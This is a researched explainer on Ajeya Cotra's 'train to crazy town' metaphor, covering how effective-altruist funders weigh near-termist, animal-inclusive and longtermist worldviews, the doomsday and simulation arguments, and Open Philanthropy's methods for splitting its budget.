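# Ajeya Cotra's "train to crazy town" and how far to follow strange arguments

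## What Cotra meant by the train to crazy town

The "train to crazy town" is a metaphor for following an argument about how to do good as its conclusions grow stranger. Each conclusion is a stop, and people get off when they reach one they find too strange to act on. The image comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who spoke of "a train going to crazy town" in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released on 19 January 2021 (Wiblin and Harris, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*). Later writers often shorten it to "the crazy train". Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, both belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and reasoning how to help others as much as they can.

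### The money behind the metaphor

Cotra had a practical reason to think about strange arguments. Open Philanthropy expected to give away billions of dollars, and as a senior research analyst she studied how to divide the money among very different kinds of giving. She had joined in July 2016, after a degree in electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, when Open Philanthropy was separating from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's main backer was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who intend to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, says it has helped the couple give more than $4 billion so far (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

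The organisation sorted its options into "worldviews". In a 2018 update on its priorities, Open Philanthropy defined a worldview as a highly debatable set of beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Moral values go into it, and so do beliefs about facts and habits of method, such as how far to trust a calculation built mostly from guesses. Three worldviews dominated the discussion:

- On the longtermist worldview, a grant is good to the extent that it improves the odds of things going well for civilisation over the very long run.
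- On the near-termist, human-centred worldview, what counts is how much a grant improves human lives over a shorter period. Animals do not enter into it.
- The near-termist, animal-inclusive worldview has the same short horizon but gives animals significant moral weight.

Cotra explained why choosing among these worldviews is harder than picking the one most likely to be right: expected value also depends on how much is at stake. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. A grant with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 lives, so by this measure it beats a grant that will certainly save 50. The formula doesn't limit how large the values may be. A funder could therefore give the longtermist worldview a 1% or 10% chance of being right and still conclude,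 as Cotra pointed out, that all the money should go there, because so much more is at stake if that worldview is right.

### The line, stop by stop

Cotra never listed the stops in order, and she explicitly named only one, where existential risk takes priority. But she called the question about animals "very analogous". Both questions arise only for someone who has already decided to help strangers and to use numbers in choosing how, so that decision is a natural first stop.

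The premise there is that a stranger's welfare matters as much as a neighbour's, and that a donor should compare charities by how much good each dollar does. This replaces the usual habit of giving to one's own town or country, or to a cause with a personal connection. Most donors never board the train. According to Coefficient Giving, the vast majority of giving goes to areas that donors choose from personal passion or experience. Cotra named "charity starts at home" as the clearest example of an outlook that Open Philanthropy excluded. She still felt its pull when videos of police violence during the George Floyd protests drew her towards repairing American institutions, a cause she judged borderline and probably excluded too.

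The next step adds the premise that animal suffering matters at least a little. Because money can help far more animals than people, even a small weight on their suffering can favor spending on animals. Karnofsky (2016) made this comparison for Open Philanthropy in *Worldview Diversification*. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Campaigns to get companies to switch to cage-free eggs spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years. So $100 buys either one human year or 10,000 hen-years.

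Cotra said that animals should take the vast majority of near-termist effort whether one values them at 10% of humans, 1%, or even 0.001%. Whether this holds at 0.001% depends on the cost estimates. On Karnofsky's numbers, helping hens does a hundred times as much good per dollar as the malaria charity if a hen-year is worth 1% of a human year, and the same amount if it is worth 0.01%. At 0.001%, the malaria charity does ten times as much good. Open Philanthropy later used a hypothetical more favourable to hens, in which a dollar improves 1,000 hen-years and it takes $500 to improve one human year by the same amount. On those numbers, helping hens still does five times as much good at 0.001%. The difference matters little to her point, since under the animal-inclusive worldview, as Open Philanthropy describes it, the relevant fish, birds and mammals are generally valued at 1% of humans or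 more.

The donor also doesn't have to be convinced that chickens matter. Someone who thinks a chicken is equally likely to count for 1% as much as a human or for nothing can treat it as counting for 0.5%. A grant that helps 300,000 chickens is then better than one that helps 1,000 people. Helping animals therefore displaces helping the poorest people alive, the goal that won at the previous stop. A donor who wants to get off here can deny that animals have any claim on us, or can distrust calculations that multiply by guessed moral weights. Open Philanthropy thought this distrust was one of the main reasons people hold the human-centred worldview.

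The stop that Cotra did name requires a moral premise and a factual one. The moral premise is the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy people makes the world better. As Cotra explains it, creating a person whose life is worth living is comparable to saving a life. The usual alternative is the person-affecting view, which holds that creating extra happy people does not count as a good.

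The factual premise is that the future could be enormous. The standard estimate comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, our region of the universe, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each could sustain 10^10 people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at any one time, and every second's delay in settling it would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. If minds can run on computers, the figure rises to about 10^29 lives per second, because one star could power 10^42 operations a second, enough to simulate 10^25 human brains.

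Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, although this looks like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Even a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of a billion years, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point risk of never settling space. A utilitarian who accepts the total view should therefore put nearly all effort into reducing existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Even on the biological estimate, raising the chance of settlement by just one in a billion is worth 10^14 lives for every century that the settlement lasts.

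Cotra added that a long future on Earth, with dangers much like today's, would not have persuaded her and her colleagues to make existential risk their first priority. Simple arithmetic supports this. If the chance of extinction is 10% in every century forever, humanity can expect to survive nine more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to ten, a gain of one century. If risk instead falls close to zero once people have spread through space, removing a 10% risk now gains a tenth of everything that follows. The argument therefore needs a future that is safe as well as large. When she was asked soon afterwards whether safety required leaving the solar system, Cotra said it might not, but that she would feel significantly less certain of a safe future without expansion into space.

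People who reach this stop drop nearly every other cause, including helping the poor and farm animals. Common-sense altruists also want to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, as Cotra observed, but they treat these as two causes among several, and their reasons don't depend on how many people might one day live in space.

### Two ways of working

Cotra used the image of a train to describe the colleagues who would not go this far. "I sometimes think of it as a train going to crazy town," she said. The near-termists get off before concluding from astronomical waste that existential risk is the only concern. The longtermists stay on, and "there may be further stops." She then mentioned the doomsday and simulation arguments, which had made her less willing to continue.

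People often described the split as a quarrel between the total view and the person-affecting view. Cotra thought this assigned near-termists a philosophical commitment that many of them did not hold. They funded Target Malaria, an ambitious attempt to eradicate the disease, partly because it would protect people not yet born, and they valued work on climate change for similar reasons. They cared about the future as broadly altruistic people do, but they would not accept that a bigger world is a better one and then abandon every other goal for that reason.

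She preferred to describe two bets on how a foundation might do better than others. The longtermist team was trying to be the best utilitarian philosophers it could and win by choosing better goals, while the near-termist team was trying to be the best utilitarian economists and win by measuring more carefully. Somewhat surprisingly, the longtermists, who had followed expected-value reasoning furthest, used far fewer quantitative estimates in their daily work. Their reasoning had led them to causes where perhaps ten people in the world were active, so most of their effort went into finding and persuading potential grantees. Near-termists could take a list of hundreds of options, such as work on air pollution in India, and work out how many lives each would improve per dollar.

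Robert Wiblin, who was interviewing her, suggested that commitments without a theory behind them might just be a mistake. Cotra did not claim that a rigorous philosopher would defend them, but she saw some merit in not going all in on what one believes a rigorous philosophical accounting would recommend. Her reply concerns how much to trust such an accounting and does not refute the astronomical waste argument.

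She also listed more specific reasons for stopping: doubts about the total view, doubts that anyone can do much about existential risk, and unease about work that gives little feedback on whether it is succeeding. She said these reasons are mixed together in practice, but they are worth separating because someone who rejects the total view can point to a premise they dispute, while someone who only finds the conclusion too weird can't, and could have made the same complaint about the chickens.

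### The listeners' correction

Four days after the interview came out, listeners objected to how Cotra had described the longtermist position. In a forum thread that Eevee (2021) had opened about the episode, a commenter called MichaelA wrote that Cotra seemed to equate existential risk with extinction, to treat the total view as a requirement of longtermism, and to make existential risk its only concern. Longtermists need not accept any of these. An unrecoverable dystopia is also an existential catastrophe, and it would be terrible for the people living in it whether or not creating happy people is good. Some longtermists reject the idea that creating happy people is good and work to prevent vast future suffering. Others look for lasting changes in humanity's course that fall short of existential catastrophe. Another commenter, jackmalde, added that extinction could also matter enormously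 under average utilitarianism if the future would be good.

MichaelA expected that Cotra knew all this and had been speaking loosely in the interview, and asked her the questions in a question-and-answer thread she had scheduled for the start of February. In that thread, Cotra's *AMA* (2021), she called the total view "one important route to long-termism" and said that others were possible. For example, someone deeply unsure about what is valuable might still want humanity to become safer, wiser and richer, since that would make it easier to find out. She said that Open Philanthropy cared about extinction, other existential catastrophes, and turning "okay" futures into very good ones. Its longtermism also included animals. MichaelA reported on 2 February that they basically agreed.

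With this correction, the stops no longer form a single sequence. Animals and the far future are separate questions, so a longtermist can count only humans or every creature that can suffer. A person can also reject the total view and stay on the train, but rejecting it removes most of the force of Cotra's version, which depends on the number of people who might exist. Bostrom worked through this case in 2003. If only people who exist or will exist anyway matter, and none of them will live to enjoy the settled universe, then sudden extinction takes about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. He considered that comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, a very important concern but not a completely dominating one. The stakes become astronomical again only if some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the settled universe, and Bostrom thought it unwarranted to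 put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%.

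## Following the argument further to see where it leads

Before acting on an argument, it makes sense to check what else its premises imply. Bostrom's premise that the future could be enormous has implications unrelated to charity. Cotra encountered them while researching the future's possible size for Open Philanthropy.

### Minds on computers

Cotra read papers and interviewed people about how many stars there are, how fast a spacecraft could go and how much it could carry, looking for the most modest assumptions that would still imply a large future with little risk of extinction. She first considered biological humans settling a small number of planets, which she came to think was "fairly dicey to defend". A ship carrying a self-sustaining colony would have to be huge, so it would be expensive to build and, at high speed, easy for dust to destroy. The colonists would then need a planet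 they could make habitable. She also doubted that anyone would pay for the project, because settlers around another star couldn't send anything home soon enough to interest investors. A whole civilisation would have to want it for its own sake.

Most of these problems go away if the settlers are human minds uploaded to computers. Small craft are cheap enough to send many and lose a few, and Cotra thought one motivated company might manage it once the technology existed. She pictured a craft between the size of a golf ball and a football, with software and robotics flexible enough to build more computers out of whatever it landed on. She was less certain about the software than about the spacecraft.

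These doubts hardly change the expected size of the future. Wiblin suggested that if the odds of reaching other stars are about even, the expected value of the future only halves, and Cotra agreed. Half of 10^40 lives still far outnumbers everything alive today. Only a much stranger kind of argument could lower the number enough to matter. The reliance on computers leads to one such argument, because if a computer can run a human mind, our own minds might be running on one.

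### The doomsday argument

Under the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter first put forward, we can infer from our early place in history that history will probably be short. Cotra explained it with a thought experiment. God flips a coin and, depending on the result, makes either 10 boxes or 10 billion. He numbers them from 1 and puts a person in each. You wake up in a box, walk outside and see that yours is number 3.

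Before you look, you might think the two worlds equally likely, since the coin was fair. You have a 1 in 10 chance of getting number 3 in the small world and a 1 in 10 billion chance in the large one. The number you saw is therefore a billion times more probable in the small world, so starting from even odds, you should now favour the small world by a billion to one. This relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist in whichever world is real.

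Wiblin supplied the figures for our case. Perhaps 100 billion humans have lived so far. If there will be a trillion in all, we are in the first tenth, which isn't surprising, but if there will be 1,000 trillion, we are in the first ten-thousandth. Our position is 1,000 times more probable if the smaller total is right, so even someone who began 99% confident of the larger one should end up about 91% confident of the smaller. This is bad news for a funder, because the future is smaller than it looked and whatever cuts it short is probably, as Cotra put it, "a lot more intractable than you thought".

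Wiblin objected that the argument seems to prove too much, because it lets someone who has looked at almost nothing conclude that humanity will destroy itself. Cotra shared the suspicion, but she pointed out that the main alternative, the self-indication assumption, has a similar fault. Under that assumption, your existence is already evidence for a world with more people in it. Before looking at your number, you should favour the large world by a billion to one, because it has a billion times as many people. Seeing number 3 then favours the small world by the same factor, which brings you back to exactly even odds, because each world has just one person in box 3.

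That conclusion seems sensible, but the same assumption has stranger results in physics. Suppose there is even a small chance that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people. Your existence then favours that universe over any finite one by infinity to one, and no astronomical observations could ever provide enough evidence to reverse this. Cotra took the reasoning further. If the fact to be explained is that Rob Wiblin is having this particular conversation, rather than just that somebody exists, one should be almost certain that the universe is full of copies of Wiblin having it.

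One listener replied that all her examples involved infinity, which produces paradoxes nearly everywhere, so the problem might be infinity rather than the assumption. The doomsday argument, by contrast, looks suspicious without any infinities. Cotra broadly agreed that self-indication was somewhat less suspicious, but added that a big enough finite world would keep most of the weirdness. She seems right. If two theories of physics are equally well supported and one implies a trillion times as many people, self-indication favours it by a trillion to one before anyone runs an experiment. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem. Self-sampling produces its own version if the theories disagree about how long the world will last. Someone living early in history must then favour the shorter-lasting world by a trillion to one, also without an experiment.

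Overconfidence about the universe therefore can't settle the choice between the two assumptions. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) makes the stronger claim that anyone who rejects self-indication has to accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. It also argues that the presumptuous philosopher is not a convincing objection to self-indication. Cotra leaned the same way, though she admitted this was partly because she wanted "to end up with a normal conclusion".

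Anyone who follows her escapes the doomsday argument but has to take the possibility of an infinite universe very seriously, which leads to the problem of infinite ethics. If there are already infinitely many happy people, total wellbeing is infinite whether or not you save another life, so total utilitarianism gives you no reason to prefer saving it. Cotra did not know whether anyone could find a version of total utilitarianism that still works in such a world.

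### The simulation argument

A second argument is that, even if the future is large, we may not be living before it. A civilisation with vast numbers of computers might use a few of them to simulate its own past, including the period when humans lived on one planet and seemed to be on the verge of settling space. If it ran enough of these simulations, most people with experiences like ours would be inside one. Bostrom set out this reasoning in 2003. Harris stressed in *Summary: Simulation expectation*, an account of a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, that the argument can only be as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones.

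Cotra was interested in what this does to the ratio between the value of the future and the value of the present. Call that ratio N, and suppose that a fraction f of everything in the future consists of simulations of times like ours. Besides the one original present, there are then about f × N simulated ones. People in all of them have the same evidence, so suppose they also make the same choice. If they choose to help those around them, the benefit occurs 1 + f × N times. If they choose to protect the long-term future, their efforts succeed only in the original, because the simulations have no such future ahead of them, and the benefit is N. Dividing the second by the first gives

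N / (1 + f × N), which is always less than 1/f.

If the future devotes 0.1% of its resources to these simulations, it can outweigh the present by a factor of at most 1,000. A larger future doesn't raise this limit, because the number of simulations grows in proportion to N. If N is 10^40, for example, there are 10^37 simulated presents.

Such simulations may never exist, so we assign them a probability p. The expected number of presents is then 1 + p × f × N, and for a very large future the ratio is roughly 1/(p × f). *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in the journal *Analysis*, reports that Bostrom puts the chance that we are simulated at about 20%. If p is 20% and f is one in a million, the future outweighs the present by a factor of about 5 million.

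The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that one's choice is repeated in every copy. Tomasik (2016), in *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism*, also assumed that when people like us help others in the short run, their good deeds are duplicated many times over. Someone who counts only the effects of their own act gets a very different answer. If they put a 20% chance on being simulated, they have an 80% chance of being in the original, so the future keeps 80% of its lead, or 8 × 10^39 where N is 10^40. Under self-indication, however, being in our position is strong evidence of being simulated, because worlds full of simulations contain far more people in our position. That would bring their answer back to roughly 1/(p × f) without any appeal to copies.

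The simulations must also end before they reach a large future of their own, and they must contain real beneficiaries. If a simulation models one person in detail and everyone else only superficially, a donation inside it helps no one. That is a reason to think f may be much smaller than one in a million.

In the interview, Cotra used a rougher version of the calculation. If someone starts out thinking that the future holds 10^40 people for each one in the present, she said, admitting even a one in 10 million chance of being wrong about simulations cuts the ratio to 10 million. This treats p and f as a single number. If p is one in 10 million and f is 0.1%, the ratio is 10 billion, but that difference is small compared with the drop from 10^40. The argument leaves the original ratio intact only if p × f is no larger than about one in 10^40, and Cotra found it hard to be that sure of anything.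 People already re-enact American Civil War battles, and a tiny share of our descendants with a similar hobby and very good computers would be enough to make the simulations.

A ratio of 10 million does not, however, make the near-termists' case stronger than the longtermists'. If the present's value lies in the roughly 8 billion people now alive, saving 1,000 of them preserves about one part in 8 million of it. A longtermist grant does as much good if it raises the chance of the large future by one in 80 trillion. Even with a ratio of 1,000, it only has to raise the chance by one in 8 billion. But longtermists can no longer win with an arbitrarily small probability, so it starts to matter again whether anyone can really reduce existential risk, which was one of the near-termists' doubts.

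Cotra noticed that the argument goes further. If we are probably simulated, most of the effects of anything we do may lie outside the simulation. For example, our actions might change how much computing power it uses, and so how much its owners have left for other purposes. Those effects would then override both camps' goals, much as astronomical waste had overridden everything before it. People who work on AI safety generally want AI to share human goals. But if someone built our world for a purpose, Cotra was unsure whether we should find out what it was and use AI to help them achieve it, or not cooperate with them at all.

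### Two reasons for stopping

Before this project, Cotra was at her "peak astronomical waste fanaticism." Afterwards she said she had found her limit. She would still take astronomical waste very seriously, along with the idea that humanity is living through a critical period of existential risk, and would probably spend most of her energy on that. She knew there were more stops beyond hers, but said, "I don't know where they lead." She abandoned the project without publishing it because reaching particular conclusions would have meant following the argument much further.

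When Cotra first encountered the astronomical waste argument, it struck her as very weird, and she told herself that she was being silly or failing to respond properly to large numbers. Now the same style of reasoning had led her to a conclusion she was uncomfortable with, though she had not found a mistake in the simulation argument. She could hardly dismiss people who had felt that discomfort about astronomical waste, and she became readier to listen to the part of herself that had felt it too.

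Wiblin stopped at about the same place, but for a different reason. He was happy with weird ideas and did not want to call these ones crazy, but he said he was tempted to "stop where the tractability ended for me". He could see how the importance of the long-term future might change what he did, whereas the simulation argument felt slippery, and more analysis of it seemed unlikely to change his behaviour.

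His reason, lack of traction, supports near-termists less than hers, discomfort. If discomfort can justify getting off the train, it can justify getting off early, since plenty of people also find the case for existential risk uncomfortable. Lack of traction applies only to particular questions, and there are obvious things to do about pandemics or AI. Good research could also provide the missing traction. Cotra said she would be interested in funding that research and that it might be the most neglected question in global priorities relative to its importance. She counted at least two people thinking about it "on a timeline", which she rounded down to zero.

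### What became of the stop she chose

Cotra's other large project at the time was forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the great economic revolutions did. In the January 2021 interview, her median was between 2050 and 2060, depending on how she felt that day, and she gave it a 12% to 15% chance of arriving by 2036. The forecast mattered for the same budget question as the stars did, because a funder could leave the problem to somebody else if transformative AI was a century off.

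Her work moved in that direction. In 2024 she led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours. She then joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2026) described her job there as working out how people could lose control of advanced AI.

Her timeline had shortened by the time she returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview recorded on 20 October 2025. She told Wiblin that by the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely from a computer. This milestone differs slightly from the one she had forecast in 2021, but she expected the physical economy to follow quickly, perhaps within a year or two. She saw a pretty good chance that by 2050, her old median, the world would be as different from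 today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers.

Even her shorter-range forecasts proved too cautious. METR rates a software task by how long it would take a human expert, and in January 2026 the best AI it had measured could complete five-hour tasks about half the time. Cotra's median forecast was that this figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. On 5 March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours. The measurement was noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. She now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December.

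In November METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic had been running at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI's own contribution to the research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much research labour must have sped up to produce that pace. AI improves through both better methods and more computing power, so doubling the overall pace through methods alone would require them to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. After accounting for the easiest discoveries having been made first, she estimated a roughly tenfold speedup, with a lot of uncertainty. She wrote that if the acceleration feeds on itself, the naive extrapolation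 implies superintelligence within a year.

That extrapolation may turn out wrong, but if it does, people will be able to tell. Seven weeks after she made her January forecast, a new model made it look far too low. No model release or company report could show that she is wrong about how much computing power a far-future civilisation will use to simulate people like us.

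## Dividing money between worldviews instead of choosing one

A funder has to make grants before anyone can answer questions like these. Open Philanthropy responded by splitting its money into buckets, one for each worldview it found highly plausible, and using each bucket to pursue that worldview's goals. It can then compare a longtermist grant with other longtermist grants rather than with bednets. It still has to decide how large each bucket should be, and Cotra described three ways of doing so in the interview that Eevee shared.

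A funder who is unsure which worldview is right could give everything to the one with the most at stake. Philosophers call the general rule maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means maximising expected value with the funder's credence in each moral view as the probability. The funder could instead divide the money in proportion to credence. In an example from Open Philanthropy's 2018 update, a funder has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but B's opportunities, if B is right, are 1,000 times as good as A's are if A is right. Dividing by credence gives A $80 of every $100. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives B all of it, because B's expected value is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 and A's is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

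Cotra's remaining option was a fairness agreement, a deal that supporters of the different worldviews would have made before they knew the facts. Under it, more money would go to whichever worldview turned out to have unusually good opportunities. She wanted a mix of all three options, and suggested putting perhaps a quarter of the money under fairness agreements. Her colleagues would have chosen different mixes, but she doubted that the shares they would give to longtermism differed by much more than a factor of two.

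### How far diminishing returns go

The simplest reason to split a budget is that each extra dollar does less good as more money goes to the same area. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) expected tens of millions of dollars a year to cover the best opportunities in areas such as farm animal welfare or AI risk. Beyond that point, he guessed that ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

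Karnofsky then imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, it does 5 in the best one. On his guess that ten times the money does twice the good, putting the whole budget into the best worldview yields 2 × 5 = 10 units, while putting a tenth into each yields 5 + 9 = 14. If the best worldview is r times as good as the others, these totals become 2r and r + 9, so an even split does more good only if r is less than 9. The result also depends on the guess about returns. If ten times the money did three times the good, putting the whole budget into the best of the ten worldviews would yield 15 units, compared with 14 for the even split.

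Uncertainty about what each worldview is worth strengthens the case for spreading money across them. Karnofsky added the possibility that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. If every worldview is equally likely to be either, putting all the money into the one that seems best yields 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.8 × 10 = 208 units on average. Spreading the money always gains the 1,000 units and yields about 1,011 in total.

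A funder can also split unevenly. Suppose every tenfold increase in spending doubles the good done, at any scale. In the original example, the best split then gives the top worldview about 53% of the budget and yields 15.7 units. On this curve every worldview gets some money, however good the top one is, so near-termists would seem to keep a share alongside longtermists.

The near-termists' share is tiny, though. Cotra said that longtermists take the future to be roughly 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. If a longtermist grant is 10 billion times as good as a near-termist one, the bottom of that range, the same curve gives near-termists about five millionths of a dollar out of a $1 billion budget. Karnofsky himself had said that the argument holds only for worldviews with reasonably similar expected value, and he thought a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably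 outweigh diminishing returns. He put the plausible worldviews "in the same ballpark" partly because he was unsure about this way of modelling expected value. So his doubt about the method keeps near-termists in the budget, and the arithmetic applies only to someone who already shares that doubt.

Cotra made the same distinction. Diminishing returns explain why longtermists fund biosecurity as well as AI, although they think AI is probably the bigger problem. They might also lead animal-inclusive funders, who care about people too, to help people once they had helped animals enough. But longtermists would always prefer a long shot at improving the future to helping people today, or would save the money until something better came up.

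The argument doesn't apply to small donors either. Karnofsky did not think that someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, should diversify. Gifts of that size rarely use up the good opportunities in a field.

### Worldviews with no common unit

Another defence of splitting is that the 10 billion figure doesn't compare like with like. Suppose you have 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view, on which a chicken counts for 1% of a human, and 90% in the human-centred view, on which it counts for nothing. If you measure everything in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.1% of a human on average. At Open Philanthropy's hypothetical costs ($1 for 1,000 hen-years, $500 for one human year), a dollar spent on hens then does 500 times as much good as a dollar spent on humans.

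The comparison can also be made in chicken lives. A human is worth 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centred one. If that number is a trillion, a human is worth about 900 billion chickens on average, and helping humans comes out ahead by a factor of 1.8 million. It would still come out ahead by a factor of 200,000 if the credences in the two views were swapped. This calculation and the earlier one assume the same facts about the world. Open Philanthropy found the earlier one more intuitive but knew of no principle for choosing it. It thought a similar problem arose in weighing a vast happy population that might never exist against better lives for people who will exist anyway.

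Methods can also lack a common measure. Some near-termists object to any calculation that rests mostly on guesses. A funder that handles this objection by assigning it a probability and multiplying has already assumed that the objection is wrong.

These arguments are the best reply to swamping, since a ratio of 10 billion is meaningless without a shared unit. But they apply to only some of the people who get off the train. Open Philanthropy thought that if the only doubt about animals were the factual question of whether they are conscious, an ordinary expected-value calculation would be the right way to handle it. By that standard, someone who accepts the total view and the longtermists' methods, and doubts only that the future will be large or that anyone can make it safer, has no separate claim on the budget. The calculation would send the money to the longtermists even if there were only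 a 1% chance that this person was wrong.

Coefficient Giving now considers the lack of a common scale the most compelling reason to diversify. In *Worldview diversification*, it concedes that this position is controversial in philosophy and that acting on it means not maximising impact by any single standard.

### Deals between worldviews

If worldviews have no common unit, a funder can treat them like people with different values who must share a budget. Karnofsky imagined such people negotiating behind a veil of ignorance, before they know how much money each will have. Suppose there are ten of them and one will get the whole budget. By his estimate of returns, a winner who spends it all on a favourite cause gets 2 units of what that person values, and a winner who shares it equally gets 1. Without an agreement to share, each person has a one in ten chance of 2 units, an average of 0.2,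 whereas with an agreement each is certain to get 1. All ten should therefore agree, including the longtermist who thinks more is at stake, because each person counts only their own units.

The argument for dividing the money is weakest where it compares worldviews to people. Ten people with different values may each have a claim to fair treatment, but a funder who is unsure which of ten theories is true doesn't obviously owe anything to the nine false ones. Karnofsky answered that choosing between worldviews partly means choosing which people to sympathise with, but this fits moral disagreements better than factual ones.

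Open Philanthropy also found it intuitive that a worldview should get extra money when it has an exceptional opportunity, which it called the "outlier opportunities" principle. In its example, a funder has $100 million to divide between hens and GiveWell's charities, at the costs given above. If a hen-year is worth 0.5% of a human year, a dollar spent on hens does as much good as improving 5 human years, which is 2,500 times as much as a dollar given to GiveWell's charities. Then someone finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million. At 2 human years per dollar, the treatment is 1,000 times as good as GiveWell's charities but only 40% as good as helping hens, so a funder using a single metric would turn it down.

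Funding the treatment would take $1 million, or 1%, from the budget for hens. According to the human-centred worldview, that $1 million would do ten times as much good as the entire $100 million would at GiveWell's usual rate. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it. The principle is harder to apply to real cases, because someone has to decide what counts as unusual.

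Fairness agreements are one attempt to answer that, based on what each worldview's supporters would have expected. Suppose longtermists and near-termists have $50 million each, and the world is equally likely to turn out dangerous or safe. A million dollars buys longtermists 10 units of what they value in a dangerous world and 1 in a safe one, while near-termists get 4 of their own units in either. Without a deal, longtermists can expect 275 units and near-termists 200. If they agree that longtermists will have $75 million of the total in a dangerous world and $15 million in a safe one, longtermists can expect about 383 units and near-termists 220. Both gain, and nobody has to convert one kind of unit into the other.

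The agreement between worldviews is hypothetical, so the funder has to guess what information it would have been based on. Cotra found the idea compelling, but this problem made her wary of giving it much of the budget. For example, whether more animals are suffering on factory farms than one should have expected depends on whether the expectation dates from the start of the Industrial Revolution or from some other time.

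Cotra considered several dates for the imagined deal between worldviews. If they had made it when large-scale philanthropy began, perhaps in the 1800s, the worldviews focused on animals and existential risk might have asked for their money now. The global poverty worldview might have wanted more of its money in the 1950s or 1960s, when poverty was worse and donors could already do something about it. Her favourite version used what people at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy expected when they started out, around 2010. If helping chickens then turned out to be surprisingly cheap, chickens should get more. Wiblin thought it strange to privilege the views of a few staff members in 2010, and Cotra agreed that the approach was messy.

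The purest version of the argument starts at the beginning of the universe, before anyone knows how large it will be. Suppose the universe has a 1 in 2 chance of being size 2, a 1 in 4 chance of being size 4, a 1 in 8 chance of being size 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected size, so the total is infinite, and any finite set of possibilities makes up a negligible part of it. Longtermists would therefore give up nearly all their influence in smaller universes, including one like ours, for more influence in the largest. When a listener asked about this later, Cotra agreed that the argument works only if the expected size is infinite. If the chances of larger universes fall fast enough, longtermists have a reason to keep some money in a universe like ours.

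Changing the date of the agreement can thus reverse the result. In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected fairness agreements to favour longtermists, because the prospect of transformative AI made the present an unusually good time to influence the long-term future. Under the deal at the beginning of time, longtermists lose money. Cotra would have applied that deal to only a small part of her quarter and used the less principled versions for the rest. Her mix limits the damage if any one method is wrong, but the theory of fairness agreements gives no reason for setting the share at a quarter.

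### What the funder learns

Splitting money can help the funder itself. If it backs ten unrelated long shots, each with a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, so if all ten fail, it has some reason to think it is choosing badly. If it backs only one, it learns almost nothing from a failure. Karnofsky also wanted Open Philanthropy's staff to know several fields, in case it changed its mind, and to be able to advise donors with different views.

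Cotra saw Open Philanthropy as a bet that careful, quantitative philanthropy could work. She did not want to risk making that bet look like a failure by putting all the money into one kind of giving, especially one where it is hard to learn from mistakes or see results within a lifetime. Wiblin found reasons like these more persuasive than the philosophical ones.

A committed longtermist can accept these arguments too, since a funder with better judgement and a better reputation will also do more for the long-term future. But the arguments support near-termist grants only for their side effects, and only until those run out. Open Philanthropy treated "straightforward charity" (plainly useful help for people in need) this way. Karnofsky suspected that if he were less immersed in AI risk, he would distrust a funder that gave nothing to such charity, and others on the board worried about self-deception.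 He thought less than 1% of the money seemed clearly too little, and more than 50% too much if other opportunities looked far better. He settled on about 10%.

### Which worldviews belong on the list

All of these methods start from a list of worldviews. In 2024 the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued that Open Philanthropy's list was wrong, because its human-centred, near-termist worldview lacked a sound foundation. Someone who cares only about the near term and has no bias towards their own species may have to put vast numbers of shrimp ahead of poor people. Common sense doesn't require that, so "near-termist" is a poor name for a worldview whose appeal is that it stays close to common sense.

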